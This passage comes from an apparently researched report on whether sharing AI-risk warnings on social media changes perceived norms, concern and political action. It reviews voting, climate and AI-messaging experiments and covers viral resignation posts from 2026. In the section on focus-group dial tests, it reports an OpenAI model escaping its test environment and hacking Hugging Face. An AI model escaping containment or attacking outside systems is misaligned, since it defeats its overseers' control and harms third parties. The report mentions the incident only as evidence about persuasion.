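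The message with friends' pictures raised turnout by 0.39 percentage points, or one extra voter for every 256 people. The message without pictures had no measurable effect, even though it also displayed the count, which ran into the millions. The group without pictures was relatively small, so the plain message could still have changed turnout by about half a point in either direction. But turnout was also 0.39 points higher with the pictures than with the plain message, a difference that chance alone would produce only about 2% of the time.

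The pictures raised the proportion of people who clicked "I Voted" from 17.96% to 20.04%, about five times their effect on turnout. This result is more relevant to the norm claim than the turnout result, because clicking the button is a public statement, as is admitting to a fear of AI.

Bond and colleagues also measured how the message affected recipients' friends. They called a friend close if the two people interacted on Facebook more than most pairs did. The average user had about ten close friends and 139 others.

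| Effect on a user of one friend receiving the message with pictures | Close friend | Other friend |
|---|---|---|
| Clicking "I Voted" | +0.099 points | +0.011 points |
| Voting | +0.224 points | None detected |

Acquaintances can do as much as close friends to make people willing to declare something in public, because there are so many more of them. When the effect per friend is multiplied by the number of friends, ten close friends add about 1.0 percentage point to the chance of clicking the button, and 139 other friends add about 1.5. Among friends, only close ones affected whether people voted. Bond and colleagues estimated that the message produced about 60,000 votes directly and 280,000 more through close friends, and thought that some of this influence probably happened face to face.

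If the same is true of AI risk, a public post could encourage acquaintances to voice their own worry, but getting someone to write to a politician may take a close friend and probably a conversation.

### The same experiment two years later

Jones, Bond and colleagues (2017), in *Social influence and political mobilization*, repeated the experiment during the 2012 presidential election and tested separately two ways of showing people that their friends had voted. One was a banner above the feed that listed up to four friends, much like the 2010 message, and the other was a story within the feed reporting that particular friends had voted. These stories were the closest that either experiment came to an ordinary post.

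| What users saw | Change in turnout, in percentage points | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Message with friends' pictures, 2010 | +0.39 | 0.06 to 0.72 |
| Message without pictures, 2010 | 0.00 | −0.55 to 0.55 |
| Banner and feed stories together, 2012 | +0.24 | 0.03 to 0.44 |
| Banner, 2012 | +0.12 | −0.08 to 0.32 |
| Feed stories, 2012 | +0.10 | −0.06 to 0.26 |

The combined effect in 2012 was 0.17 points in the raw comparison, which could have been due to chance. It became clearer only after Jones and colleagues adjusted for whether people had voted in 2010. About a third of the people in the analysis didn't log in on election day, so the effect looks smaller than it was for those who did.

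Jones and colleagues conclude that seeing friends' votes in the feed made people no more likely to vote. That conclusion is too strong, because the estimated effect of the feed stories was nearly as large as that of the banner, and the true effect could be anything from slightly negative to a quarter of a percentage point. There is better evidence that the banner's effect spread more between friends. Each close friend assigned the banner raised a person's chance of voting by about 0.10 percentage points, while each one assigned the feed stories raised it by 0.01, which was indistinguishable from zero.

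They suggest that the stories competed with other election posts in the feed. The stories also had no button to click and no link to a polling place. A warning about AI has the same disadvantages on a busy news day, but on a quiet day it may be the only post on the subject that a friend sees.

### Why a voting message is not an AI warning

Nearly everyone approves of voting, so a person who clicks "I Voted" risks nothing, whereas telling colleagues that AI could cause human extinction may invite ridicule. The experiments therefore don't show that friends' examples can overcome embarrassment, and the claim about norms depends on that.

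The pictures also showed that friends had already acted, and that the viewer could do the same that day. Most AI risk content shows only that the sharer holds an opinion. A post saying "I wrote to my senator about AI this morning, and it took ten minutes" is closer to what Facebook displayed in 2010, although nobody has tested whether it works better than sharing an article.

Neither experiment asked people how many of their friends they thought had voted. The pictures may have changed this perceived norm, but they could also have caught people's attention or made them feel that friends would notice if they didn't vote.

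### View counts and likes

Spartz, Su and colleagues (2015), in *YouTube, Social Norms and Perceived Salience of Climate Change*, measured what people thought others believed. They showed 616 students at a university in the American Midwest the same four-minute video about climate change. About half of the students saw a page listing 1,367,454 views for the video, and the rest saw a page listing 723. The students rated how important climate change was to most Americans and to themselves, from 0 to 100, before and after watching.

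| Average rating, before and after | 1,367,454 views | 723 views |
|---|---|---|
| Importance to most Americans | 42.5 to 46.2 | 43.3 to 44.2 |
| Importance to the student | 59.0 to 62.3 | 54.2 to 57.8 |

The high view count raised the students' estimate of other Americans' concern by about three points more than the low count did. Their own concern rose by about three and a half points in both groups. A popularity signal can therefore change a perceived norm without changing the viewer's own opinion, in line with the norm claim. Spartz and colleagues thought stronger or more frequent signals might be needed to change people's own views.

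The effect was small, however, at about a sixth of a standard deviation. It also had no clear connection to what the students remembered, since those who recalled a high count didn't give higher ratings than the others. They may have absorbed the number without remembering it, but the mismatch is also a reason to repeat the experiment. The students were 21 on average. They had to watch the whole video on a page with no other links, so they probably gave it more attention than people give a post in a feed.

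One person's share can't raise a video's view count from 723 to a million, but people can choose which video to share. This result slightly favours a popular video over an equally good one with few views. Estimates of other people's concern didn't fall in the group that saw the low count.

Likes are a more direct sign of approval than views, but they don't seem to change most people's opinions. The economist Juan Morales describes an experiment in Nieman Lab's *Can ❤️s change minds?* (2023). In 2020, Morales and four colleagues showed people in the United States, Italy and Ireland posts about COVID-19, some favouring the economy and others public health. One group saw many likes on the pro-economy posts and few on the pro-health posts, and another saw the reverse.

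The likes made no difference overall to which pandemic policies people supported. But people who used Facebook or Twitter for more than an hour a day leaned towards whichever side had more likes. These heavy users are also the people most likely to see a shared warning about AI. However, effects that appear in only one subgroup are often due to chance. Morales also notes that heavy users were more politically engaged, so the time they spent on social media may not explain the difference. The experiment measured people's own policy views, not their beliefs about what others thought, so it doesn't contradict Spartz and colleagues.

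### Changing a profile picture

Campaigns sometimes ask supporters to change their profile picture, which shows support for longer than a single post does and in more places on the site. The Independent's *Why it matters 26 million people have changed their Facebook profile picture* argues that rainbow-flag pictures matter because they convey a norm, showing people how their peers are behaving rather than telling them how to behave.

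The best data come from an earlier campaign, in March 2013, when the Human Rights Campaign, a gay rights organisation, asked its Facebook followers to change their profile picture to an equals sign because the US Supreme Court was about to consider same-sex marriage. About three million people did so within a week, and 106 million saw the pictures. In *The Diffusion of Support in an Online Social Movement*, State and Adamic used Facebook's records to study who joined in and when.

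Among those who changed their picture, the median woman had first seen eight friends' equals signs, and the median man had seen ten. After adjusting for age, politics and other characteristics, State and Adamic estimated that the first friend to change a picture multiplied a person's odds of joining in by about 2.2, and the second by a further 1.6. Later increases were smaller and almost disappeared by the sixth friend.

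People were far quicker to pass on other people's content. The most reshared photos about rumours in July 2013 typically spread after a person had seen only 1.3 to 1.5 friends share them. This fits the distinction between simple and complex contagion. If speaking up about AI follows the same pattern as the equals signs, the sixth friend to speak up matters much less than the second, and a worried person does the most good in social circles where only a few people have spoken up.

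State and Adamic acknowledge, though, that their data can't fully separate influence from homophily. They also recorded only who changed their picture, so they would miss anyone who saw six equals signs and concluded that same-sex marriage was now widely accepted, but didn't change their own.

The campaign spread well beyond followers of the Human Rights Campaign, which started it. Only 11.4% of those who joined after a friend did were following the organisation's page. But the timing was unusually good. Polls had recently found majority support for same-sex marriage (58% to 36%), after a roughly even split three years earlier, and State and Adamic suggest that many people hadn't yet noticed the change. News organisations also covered the campaign as it happened. A profile-picture campaign about AI would have the best chance in similar conditions, when opinion has just shifted and a public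 decision is a few days away.

### How large a minority needs to be

A minority can change a norm that most people follow. In *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention* (2018), Centola, Becker and colleagues formed online groups of 20 to 30 people and asked them to name a person in a photograph. Members met repeatedly in pairs and earned money when they gave the same name, so each group soon settled on one. The researchers then introduced confederates who always used a different name. The other members tended to switch to the new name when confederates made up about a quarter of the group, but usually didn't when there were fewer.

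As in the threshold models, one extra person changes the outcome only when numbers are already near the critical size. A quarter of a 12-person group chat is three people, so a worried person and two friends could be enough. A quarter of an audience of 300 Facebook friends is 75, far more than are likely to post about AI.

A quarter isn't a reliable target outside the experiment, either. Participants didn't care what the person in the photograph was called, and they lost money when their answers didn't match. People who think AI catastrophe is absurd have a reason to resist, and lose little by disagreeing with a friend's post. But people who are already worried and keep quiet don't need to change their minds, so a smaller minority might be enough to get them talking. The confederates also never gave up or changed their message, while most people who share a warning do it once or twice.

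### A few people write most of the posts

The main objection to the norm claim is that social media misrepresents what people think, so viewers either get a false impression or learn to ignore what they see. In *Inside the funhouse mirror factory* (2024), Robertson, del Rosario and Van Bavel argue that norms on social media tend to be more extreme than norms offline, which leads people to misjudge what others think (abstract in beSpacific's *Small fraction of hyperactive social media users*).

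The cause is partly that a few people post so much. Van Bavel, quoted in Birchtree's *It's just a slice*, says that 10% of users produce about 97% of political tweets. Someone who reads 100 such tweets chosen at random would see about three from the other 90% of users. On average, each person in the active tenth posts about 290 times as much as each person in the rest:

(97/10) ÷ (3/90) ≈ 290

This distortion could help AI campaigners. If people treat their feeds as a fair sample, a few hundred persistent posters could make worry about AI look widespread. This may also influence politicians, since according to the University of Bath's *The (not so) funhouse mirror factory* (2026), the false impression of broad support affects political parties and their policies.

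An exaggerated norm is fragile, however. If people test their impressions against everyday life, as Prentice and Paluck describe, someone who has read dozens of warnings online but never hears a colleague mention AI will probably decide that the posters are unusual. Campaigners who give a false impression of support also risk their credibility, which matters more when many people already find the warning hard to believe. Their opponents can create the same distortion, since a few people who post constantly can make it look as if everyone finds the danger laughable.

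Viewers who know that a few people dominate the conversation may discount what those people post. When a friend who has posted about AI every day for a year posts again, viewers learn nothing new about how many people are worried. They do learn something when a friend who normally posts only holiday photographs shares a warning. The claim that visible sharing changes perceived norms is therefore probably strongest for occasional sharers, although ranking algorithms may show their posts to fewer people. Nobody seems to have tested this directly.

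### Which group the share represents

Viewers also decide whom a sharer represents. Prentice and Paluck point out that a hotel guest's decision to reuse towels depends on both who the other guests are and how many of them reuse theirs. A nurse who sees a software engineer's warning about AI may learn what engineers think but nothing about what other nurses think. Concern would seem more widespread if the nurse saw the same warning from a colleague, a neighbour and a cousin.

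Political differences in who adopted the sign make this problem worse. Among people who saw the equals sign on a friend's profile, 12.5% of those who called themselves very liberal adopted it, compared with 4.0% of moderates and 0.8% of conservatives. A conservative who noticed ten equals signs might reasonably have concluded that liberals supported same-sex marriage, which wouldn't have made it easier to voice support for it among conservatives. The pictures could even have made opposition seem like part of being conservative, and State and Adamic mention that opponents responded with their own memes.

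The Annenberg Public Policy Center called concern about AI bipartisan, based on a 2026 survey of Americans. YouGov found a gap between liberals and conservatives in worry about extinction, but a large minority of conservatives were worried. A conservative who thinks only liberals worry about AI is therefore mistaken, and other conservatives are in the best position to correct that belief. A liberal who wants to change the perceived norm among conservative friends may do better to share an article by a conservative than one by a liberal activist, even if both make the same argument.

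### From a changed belief to changed behaviour

Seeing that something is common can make it seem more acceptable. *People Update Their Injunctive Norm and Moral Beliefs* (Deutchman, Kraft-Todd and colleagues, 2024) reports six studies, with 2,671 people in total, that described various behaviours as common or uncommon. In response, participants revised their beliefs about what others approve of and their own moral judgments. If many people appear to worry about AI, others may therefore conclude that it's acceptable to say so. But participants were told how common each behaviour was, while someone who sees a single post has to guess.

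A behaviour can influence people before it becomes common. Stanford News' *Changing behaviors may be easier when people see norms changing* reports research by the psychologists Gregg Sparkman and Greg Walton on how people act when they think a norm is shifting. Walton says that seeing others change can give people "a model of how they can change too". Someone who posts "I used to think this was science fiction, and here is what changed my mind" gives others such a model without having to pretend that most people agree.

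The evidence is weakest on whether people act differently once their perception of a norm changes. *What We Think Others Think and Do About Climate Change* tested a message about the real extent of public agreement on climate change in a study of 3,653 people in 11 countries. The message did little to promote climate action, though it may have slightly increased people's willingness to express their opinion. The norm claim predicts such an increase, but this one was tiny even though participants received accurate figures for the whole public, which are much better evidence of public opinion than a friend's post.

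A changed norm can also make people do less. In a randomised experiment, Constantino, Rinscheid and colleagues (2020, *The Source Is the Message*) found that signals from institutions changed perceived norms about climate change but crowded out individual contributions. One possible reason is that people saw less need to contribute once an institution seemed to be handling the problem. A friend's post about AI is less likely to give that impression, but seeing many such posts might convince some people that plenty of others are already working on it.

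### What is missing for AI

Experiments on norms and AI have so far focused on whether people use it. *Would I regret being different?* (2025) looks at how social norms influence attitudes towards using AI, not towards its dangers. There are signs that people underestimate how positively others feel about AI, which makes them less willing to adopt it. They may also overestimate how many others fear AI, which would weaken the norm claim because there would be no hidden worry for sharing to reveal. But someone can enjoy using a chatbot and still fear what its successors might do.

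A direct test would be fairly simple to design but would need a large sample. Researchers could recruit people who are worried about AI, ask a random half of them to post a warning, and later ask the friends of both groups how many of the people they know are worried about AI and whether they would feel comfortable raising the subject. To have an 80% chance of detecting a three-point effect like the one Spartz and colleagues found, they would need about 600 friends in each group. If only a third of the friends noticed the post, the average effect would shrink to one point and each group would need more than 5,000.

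## How audiences respond to AI risk messages and to repetition

Much of the evidence on feeds and norms comes from elections and climate change, but researchers have tested AI warnings directly by showing them to people and asking what they thought. These tests bear on one factor in the reach claim, the fraction of viewers who take in a warning. Most of them measured the response to a single exposure. The effect of repeated warnings is less certain because the best experiments on repetition were about other topics.

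### Headlines about extinction

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports the largest test, three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants read five news headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence, its present-day harms, or its benefits. A control group read nothing. ChatGPT rewrote real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the groups' headlines would differ in content but not in writing quality.

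The extinction headlines raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. A rise of that size would result if about one reader in four moved up one point and the rest didn't change. The third experiment also used a ten-point scale, and ratings on it rose by 0.31 points. That rise is about half as large relative to the length of the scale, and it was not statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of hypotheses they tested.

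The experiments mainly tested whether talk of extinction distracts people from problems such as bias, misinformation and job losses, as some critics of AI warnings argue. They found no consistent evidence that it does. In the second experiment, people who read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a difference that was borderline significant after correction. The larger third experiment didn't reproduce it. Someone who shares a warning about extinction is therefore unlikely to make friends care less about deepfakes. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that these results leave open whether such warnings divert funding or regulators' attention.

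Participants still thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harms than a catastrophe, whatever they had read. A few headlines can make extinction seem more plausible without making it people's main worry about AI.

### Articles, videos and a lecture

Longer material seems to have a larger effect. In April 2023, the Existential Risk Observatory, which tries to raise public awareness of threats to human survival, showed each of 350 Americans one of seven news articles or videos about AI risk. Before and after, participants estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction within a century. The average estimate rose by 4 to 11 percentage points, depending on the item. Concern, on a scale from 0 to 10, rose by 0.7 to 1.5 points.

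The Observatory found larger effects for outlets that participants trusted more, and for longer articles. Only 50 people saw each item, though, so when 48% moved AI up their list of extinction threats, the true figure could be anywhere from about 34% to 62%. The items also differed in much more than their publisher. Fox News did worst on most measures, but one of its two items was a clip of the White House responding to concerns about AI, while CNN's featured the AI researcher Stuart Russell arguing for a pause.

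The study also had no control group. People who answer a question, read an article about AI killing everyone and then answer the same question again can easily guess how their answer is expected to change. The problem is worse when researchers ask people to judge whether and how much their own views changed. In a pilot described in *Effective AI Outreach*, 79% of people who spent about three minutes on AI risk material said they were more concerned, but only 21% said "much more".

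*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) surveyed the audience before and after an hour-long event at Harvard in March 2026. Soares, the president of MIRI, argued that superintelligence would probably kill everyone, and Kestin, a physics lecturer, put counterarguments to him. Among the 89 people who answered both surveys, the average estimated chance of extinction or something similarly bad rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. The change depended heavily on how much people had already heard about the topic.

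| Earlier familiarity with the arguments | People | Raised their estimate | Average change, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | +12 |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | +3 |
| Expert | 10 | 0% | −4 |

These groups had given similar estimates beforehand, so a lower starting point doesn't explain why newcomers moved more. This supports the reach claim's emphasis on people who haven't heard the warning. But the groups were tiny, and the speaker is one of the study's two authors. People who spend an evening at a talk about extinction are also unusually open to the idea, whereas people who see a post didn't choose the subject and give it only a few seconds.

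Fewer Americans are now new to the argument that AI could cause human extinction. Existential Risk Observatory's *34% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk* reports surveys that asked Americans to name three events that could cause human extinction within a century. AI was mentioned by 7% in December 2022, 24% in December 2025 and 34% in the latest survey, of 300 people, in 2026. The Observatory calls this a rough measure. The other 66% aren't all new to the argument, since someone can know it well and still name nuclear war, a pandemic and climate change first. Even so, tests from 2023 probably overstate the effect the same article would have now, because more of its readers would have seen the argument before.

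### Extinction compared with other worries

Some people who work on AI risk communication think campaigners should talk about something other than catastrophic risk. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested 18 short messages, three on each of six themes, on 1,063 Americans in October 2025. Participants repeatedly saw sets of four messages and picked the most and least compelling in each. Messages about jobs and children did best. Messages about extinction did worst overall but ranked fourth of the six themes among 18- to 24-year-olds.

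Trippenbach and colleagues give three psychological reasons why people may not engage with AI risk messages. Reminders of death make people defensive, most people underestimate exponential growth, and an unprecedented danger doesn't connect to anyone's own experience. The paper suggests that much of the population may be incapable of engaging with such messages.

Their test can't support that conclusion, because forced choices only rank messages against each other. If a message about jobs gave someone a 10% chance of signing a petition and one about extinction gave them a 9% chance, that person should pick the jobs message every time. The Observatory's results also count against the idea that people dismiss the starkest warnings. The largest rise in estimated risk, 11 points, followed a Time article in which Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, called for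 shutting down advanced AI development.

Personal relevance may also matter less than Trippenbach and colleagues suppose. In the Clearer Thinking survey, Travis M. found that 55% of people were highly concerned about AI's effects on society, and only 2.4% were more worried for themselves than for society.

The objection that extinction is too abstract has better support, but an event in 2026 made the danger more concrete. In July and August, the research firm Engagious played scripts about AI risk to focus groups of conservatives and liberals, who turned dials to record their reactions. According to Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), the first script, which relied on warnings from the heads of AI companies, convinced liberals fairly well but not conservatives. The second described how an OpenAI model had escaped from its test environment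 and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Most participants hadn't heard of the incident, and many were horrified. It made catastrophe seem plausible, where in the first round it had seemed like conjecture.

Engagious changed other parts of the script between rounds, including an admission that the danger sounded like science fiction, so the incident may not explain all of the difference. Focus groups are also too small to measure an effect. Still, the comparison is a reason to share an article about something an AI system has done rather than one that quotes a famous person's fears.

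### From the survey to the feed

All of these tests made sure that people paid attention, and none measured whether the effect lasted, so the results probably overstate the effect of a social media post.

An experiment on chatbots suggests that one open attempt to persuade people can change their opinions much more than weeks of quiet argument. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez and Nikolovski (2026) gave 3,160 people a chatbot to use for eight weeks. For some, the chatbot quietly argued against the user's view of an economic policy whenever the policy came up naturally. Others used an ordinary chatbot and then had one conversation openly meant to persuade them. The eight weeks of quiet argument moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, and the single open conversation moved them by 0.36, about ten times as much. On a yes-or-no question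 about the policy, the effects were 1 and 21 percentage points.

Velez and Nikolovski conclude that survey experiments probably overstate how much chatbots persuade people in daily life. The same reasoning applies to articles in a feed because posts, like the quiet chatbot's messages, depend on an opening in whatever else a person is doing, although friends don't hide that they are sharing a warning. If a headline's effect were also ten times smaller outside the survey, the extinction headlines would raise ratings by under 0.03 points, equivalent to about one reader in 40 moving up one step. The chatbot result also suggests that asking a friend directly to read something and talk about it works better than dropping hints for years.

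### Trust in the sharer

A friend's name on a post may change how people read it. The Media Insight Project, a collaboration between the American Press Institute and the AP-NORC Center, tested the effect of a sharer's name in late 2016 with 1,489 American adults. Everyone saw the same article about diabetes in an imitation Facebook post, apparently shared by a public figure known for talking about health, such as Oprah Winfrey or the Surgeon General. Half the participants saw a sharer they had earlier said they trusted, and half saw one they had said they didn't trust. The article was also randomly labeled as coming from either the Associated Press or an invented website.

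| Sharer and apparent publisher | Thought the article got the facts right |
|---|---|
| Trusted sharer, Associated Press | 52% |
| Trusted sharer, invented website | 49% |
| Distrusted sharer, Associated Press | 32% |

Changing who shared the article made a difference of 20 points, compared with three for changing the publisher. About half the participants could recall who had shared the article, but only two in ten could recall the publisher. Yet in an earlier Media Insight Project survey, 66% of Facebook news readers said the publisher strongly affected their trust, while 48% said the same of the sharer. People seem not to notice how much the sharer influences them.

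However, the comparison isn't quite fair to publishers, because it was between trusted and distrusted sharers but between a reputable publisher and an unknown one. Among people who saw the Associated Press label, 47% of those who trusted the agency thought the facts were right, compared with 34% of those who didn't. That 13-point gap is close to the overall 16-point gap between trusted and distrusted sharers, although people who distrust the agency may be harder to convince of anything.

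The experiment also had no neutral sharer, so it can't show whether trust raises belief or distrust lowers it. This matters for someone whose friends already think of them as an alarmist, because their name could make a good article less believable. Friends might also trust a person about schools or restaurants but not about AI. One participant in the project's focus groups made this distinction and was more willing to believe a friend who worked in the relevant field. A sharer with no expertise may do better to explain why they trust the researcher in the article than to vouch for its argument.

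People may also be more likely to pass on a warning from someone they trust. When participants trusted the sharer, 38% said they were likely to share the article themselves, compared with 24% when they didn't. These were stated intentions, and far fewer people repost what they see in a real feed.

### The third time and the fifth

Repeating a message can make it more persuasive at first and then less so. In the standard experiment, Cacioppo and Petty (1979) played students a recorded argument one, three or five times in a row. Agreement was higher after three hearings than after one, and lower again after five. In the thoughts students wrote down, objections fell and then rose, while favourable thoughts rose and then fell. Cacioppo and Petty propose that the first few repetitions give people more opportunity to think an argument through, after which they get bored and start looking for faults.

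Hearing one recording five times in a single sitting is far more tedious than reading five different articles over a year. The experiment is good evidence that audiences eventually respond less favorably to repetition, but it can't show how many posts are too many.

The effect of repetition depends on how many warnings each friend sees, which can be very different from how many the sharer posts. Suppose someone posts a warning every month and each friend has a one in four chance of seeing any given post. The average friend sees three a year, but about 16% see none or only one, and another 16% see five or more. Twelve posts would be too few for some friends and, if five were the limit, too many for others. In practice, the friends who see the most would mostly be people who use the platform constantly, and they would see other people's warnings too.

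People who share AI risk content can't control how many of their posts each person sees, but they can vary the posts. If boredom comes from hearing the same thing again, a post about a new incident should lose less goodwill than another restatement of the same argument. Variety also fits Cacioppo and Petty's account of why repetition helps at first, since a different example gives people more to think about.

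### Fatigue and its lookalikes

A friend who scrolls past a warning about AI may be tired of the subject or may have one of several other reasons. The sharer can't tell which from the scrolling alone, but the best response depends on it.

| Response | Cause | What the friend might think |
|---|---|---|
| Message fatigue | Too many similar messages about one issue | "I can't read another of these" |
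| News avoidance | A wish to see less news, on one topic or in general | "I'm staying off the news this week" |
| Compassion fatigue | Emotional exhaustion from other people's suffering | "I have no sympathy left" |
| Disagreement | Judging the claim to be false | "This is science fiction" |
| Low priority | Other problems that seem more pressing | "Maybe so, but my rent is going up" |

Posting less often helps with message fatigue, but it will not persuade a friend who disagrees and needs a better argument, or remind one who saw a single warning and forgot it. Compassion fatigue probably matters least here, because a future catastrophe has no victims to feel sorry for yet, though it could affect how people respond to stories about those whom chatbots have already harmed.

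*Bad News Overload?* (Richter, 2026) reports that in the latest survey by the Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism, which covers 48 countries, an average of 42% of people said they sometimes or often avoid the news, up from 29% in 2017. *Why 40% of people are avoiding news worldwide?* (Singh, 2026) cites the institute's 2025 report, in which the most common reason was the news's effect on people's mood (39%), followed by feeling worn out by the amount of it (31%). A warning of extinction is poorly suited to people who avoid the news because of its effect on their mood, even if they have never seen such a warning before.

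People also avoid particular subjects. *Tuning out* (Kurtz, 2026) cites a Media Insight Project finding that about six in ten try to avoid news about President Trump. AI may become another such subject. In a Talker Research (2026) survey of 2,000 American adults, 54% said they were "getting tired of hearing" about AI, and 46% felt that it was everywhere and nearly impossible to escape.

That survey covered AI in general, including adverts, new features and colleagues' enthusiasm as well as warnings. Someone who is sick of an AI assistant offering to write their emails might enjoy a post criticising AI companies. Others will scroll past anything with "AI" in the headline. The figure shows that a sharer's audience is already weary of the topic, but not how much warnings contributed to that weariness.

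There is little sign that public concern about AI has fallen as warnings have multiplied, as it might have if people had tired of them. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) compares surveys from early spring and summer 2026. The share of Americans expecting AI to have a negative effect on the country went from 42% to 39%, a change well within the margin of error, and support for more regulation also held steady. But national averages can't rule out fatigue among the friends of one persistent poster, because those friends see many more warnings than most people do.

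### Belief without priority

Low priority is probably a bigger obstacle than fatigue. In Jain's poll, almost none of the 27% of voters who thought AI extinction likely ranked AI among their two most important issues. But few other voters did either. Only 6% of the whole sample ranked it that high, including about 2% who also thought extinction likely. The two groups can then be compared:

believers who prioritise AI = 2/27 ≈ 7%

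other voters who prioritise AI = (6 − 2)/(100 − 27) = 4/73 ≈ 5%

Rounding in the published figures could account for the difference. Voters who expected extinction were hardly more likely than others to treat AI as a leading issue, which is a serious problem for the theory that awareness leads to political pressure. A campaign could double the number of people who expect extinction and add almost no voters who prioritize AI.

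A survey that records only two issues per person can't distinguish someone who ranks AI third, after prices and health care, from someone who never thinks about it. People can also want action on a danger they consider unlikely. But other surveys also find that people give AI low priority. Trippenbach and colleagues analysed surveys from five countries and found that people considered AI less important than war, climate change, mental health or unemployment.

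People who seem to reject a warning about AI risk may just consider it a lower priority. The research organisation Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* examined the 26% of people who had disagreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. The most common explanation, given by 36% of them, was that other problems were more important. A friend who gives that answer needs a reason to think the danger is close, rather than another argument that it exists.

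A visible event may do more to move AI up the list than any number of posts. In a discussion of the poll, Jain compared AI with abortion, where polls failed to show how voters would react to the overturning of *Roe v. Wade* until the Supreme Court had done it. Voters in the poll opposed banning automation in most industries, but not in software engineering and manufacturing, where AI has gone furthest. If concern follows experience in this way, a shared post may matter most just after an incident, when it can explain what happened.

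### Gloom, and something to do

The largest experiment on climate messages suggests that frightening messages are better at getting people to share information than at getting them to help. Vlasceanu and colleagues (2024) tested 11 short interventions on about 59,000 people in 63 countries. One that described climate change in frightening terms increased people's willingness to share climate information on social media by 12%, more than any other. Participants could also do a dull screen task that paid for trees to be planted. None of the interventions made people do more of this task, and several made them do less.

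Alarming content may therefore look more successful than it is, because the sharer sees reposts but not whether people act afterwards. The gain in reach is also small. With *R* around 0.2, 12% more reposts would add about four exposures to a post that 100 people see. Nearly everyone in the study already knew about climate change, so they had less to learn from a frightening message than people might from a first warning about AI.

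Many AI warnings come without any action readers can take. After Coxon's post, a friend asked the technology reporter Emily Forlini what to do about "the impending AI apocalypse". Forlini (2026) complains in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030* that the post had no answer for the public.

A classic health experiment suggests that helping people plan what to do can matter more than how frightening the warning is. Leventhal, Singer and Jones (1965) gave Yale students booklets about tetanus, some much more frightening than others. Some students also got a map showing where to be vaccinated and a prompt to work out when they could go. About 28% of those with the map and prompt got the injection, compared with 3% of those without, and the more frightening booklet made no difference to how many went. The study was small, and an injection protects the person who gets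 it, whereas one letter to a politician about AI is unlikely to protect anyone. The students already knew where the health centre was, so the planning probably helped, rather than the information. Posting "Write to your senator" may therefore accomplish less than posting a link to the senator's contact form with a suggestion to use it at lunch.

Worry about AI doesn't by itself lead to a political response. Trippenbach and colleagues found in focus groups that people who feared losing their jobs to AI rarely connected this with politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain. By contrast, opposition to new data centres in people's own areas rose from 49% to 61% between the Annenberg Public Policy Center's two surveys, while respondents' expectations of AI barely changed. A local planning decision gives people something definite to oppose, though many opponents may be thinking of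 electricity bills rather than superintelligence.

Specific proposals also seem easier to accept than general ones. The conservatives in Engagious's focus groups distrusted "more regulation" but were receptive to particular measures, such as requiring companies to be able to switch off an AI system in a crisis. In the first round, participants backed the measures whether or not they worried about catastrophe. Someone sharing AI risk content may not have to convince a friend that extinction is likely before asking them to support a particular bill.

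People choosing what to share about AI risk can't assume that the posts that worry their friends most are the ones most likely to get them to act, for example by writing a letter. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports that conversations with AI systems could change both what people thought and what they did, such as signing petitions, but that the effects on attitudes didn't correlate with the effects on behaviour.

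## AI warnings that reached mass audiences in 2025 and 2026

Ordinary posts rarely reach many people, but a few AI warnings have reached millions. On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic and explained why in a thread on X. He accused Anthropic and its rival OpenAI of "gambling with our lives" in a race to superintelligence, and wrote that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Two days later the post had passed 100 million views, according to Lichtenberg. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* reported over 110 million views that week.

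Coxon wasn't a prominent figure. Gizmodo's *AI Doomlord Jacob Coxon’s Media Tour Has Begun* reports that Coxon joined OpenAI in 2023, worked on GPT-4o, and had been at Anthropic for only a few months. Coxon also acknowledged that the thread didn't reveal a secret. The Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton had put the chance of extinction from AI at 10% to 20%, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had told Axios in 2025 that there was a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly". Yet Axios describes millions of people discovering that week that AI researchers routinely make such estimates. This is encouraging for the reach claim, because it suggests that a warning can be public for years and still be news to many of the people who see it.

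Politicians responded within about 48 hours. Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, called the risk "scary as hell", and a former British Treasury minister called for an international treaty on superintelligence. Campaign groups expect awareness to build public support, which then moves politicians, but these politicians spoke before pollsters had measured the public's reaction. They must have been responding to the warning itself or to the attention it was getting.

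The post reached fewer people than its view count suggests, although Lichtenberg at one point treats 100 million views as 100 million accounts. If the average viewer saw the post twice, it reached 50 million people, and some of them scrolled straight past.

### Why this post and not the others

Other researchers had resigned with similar warnings and drawn far less attention. Lichtenberg compares three posts on X.

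| Resignation post | What the author warned of | Views |
|---|---|---|
| Jan Leike, OpenAI, May 2024 | Safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" | 6.1 million |
| Mrinank Sharma, Anthropic, February 2026 | "The world is in peril" | About 1 million in 48 hours |
| Jacob Coxon, Anthropic, September 2026 | AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade | Over 100 million within days |

Being an insider may have been necessary, but it can't explain the difference, because all three were insiders and Lichtenberg describes Coxon's predecessors as more senior and better credentialed. Gizmodo found the reaction puzzling partly because the journalist Robert Wright had just published a book on the subject with a similar attitude and tone.

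The wording may have mattered more than Lichtenberg suggests. Lichtenberg calls Leike's post "nearly identical" to Coxon's, but in the quoted line Leike complains about one company's priorities, and the line quoted from Sharma doesn't mention AI. Coxon named the danger, the victims and the date in one sentence, so people who share the post without reading the rest of the thread can still pass on the whole warning.

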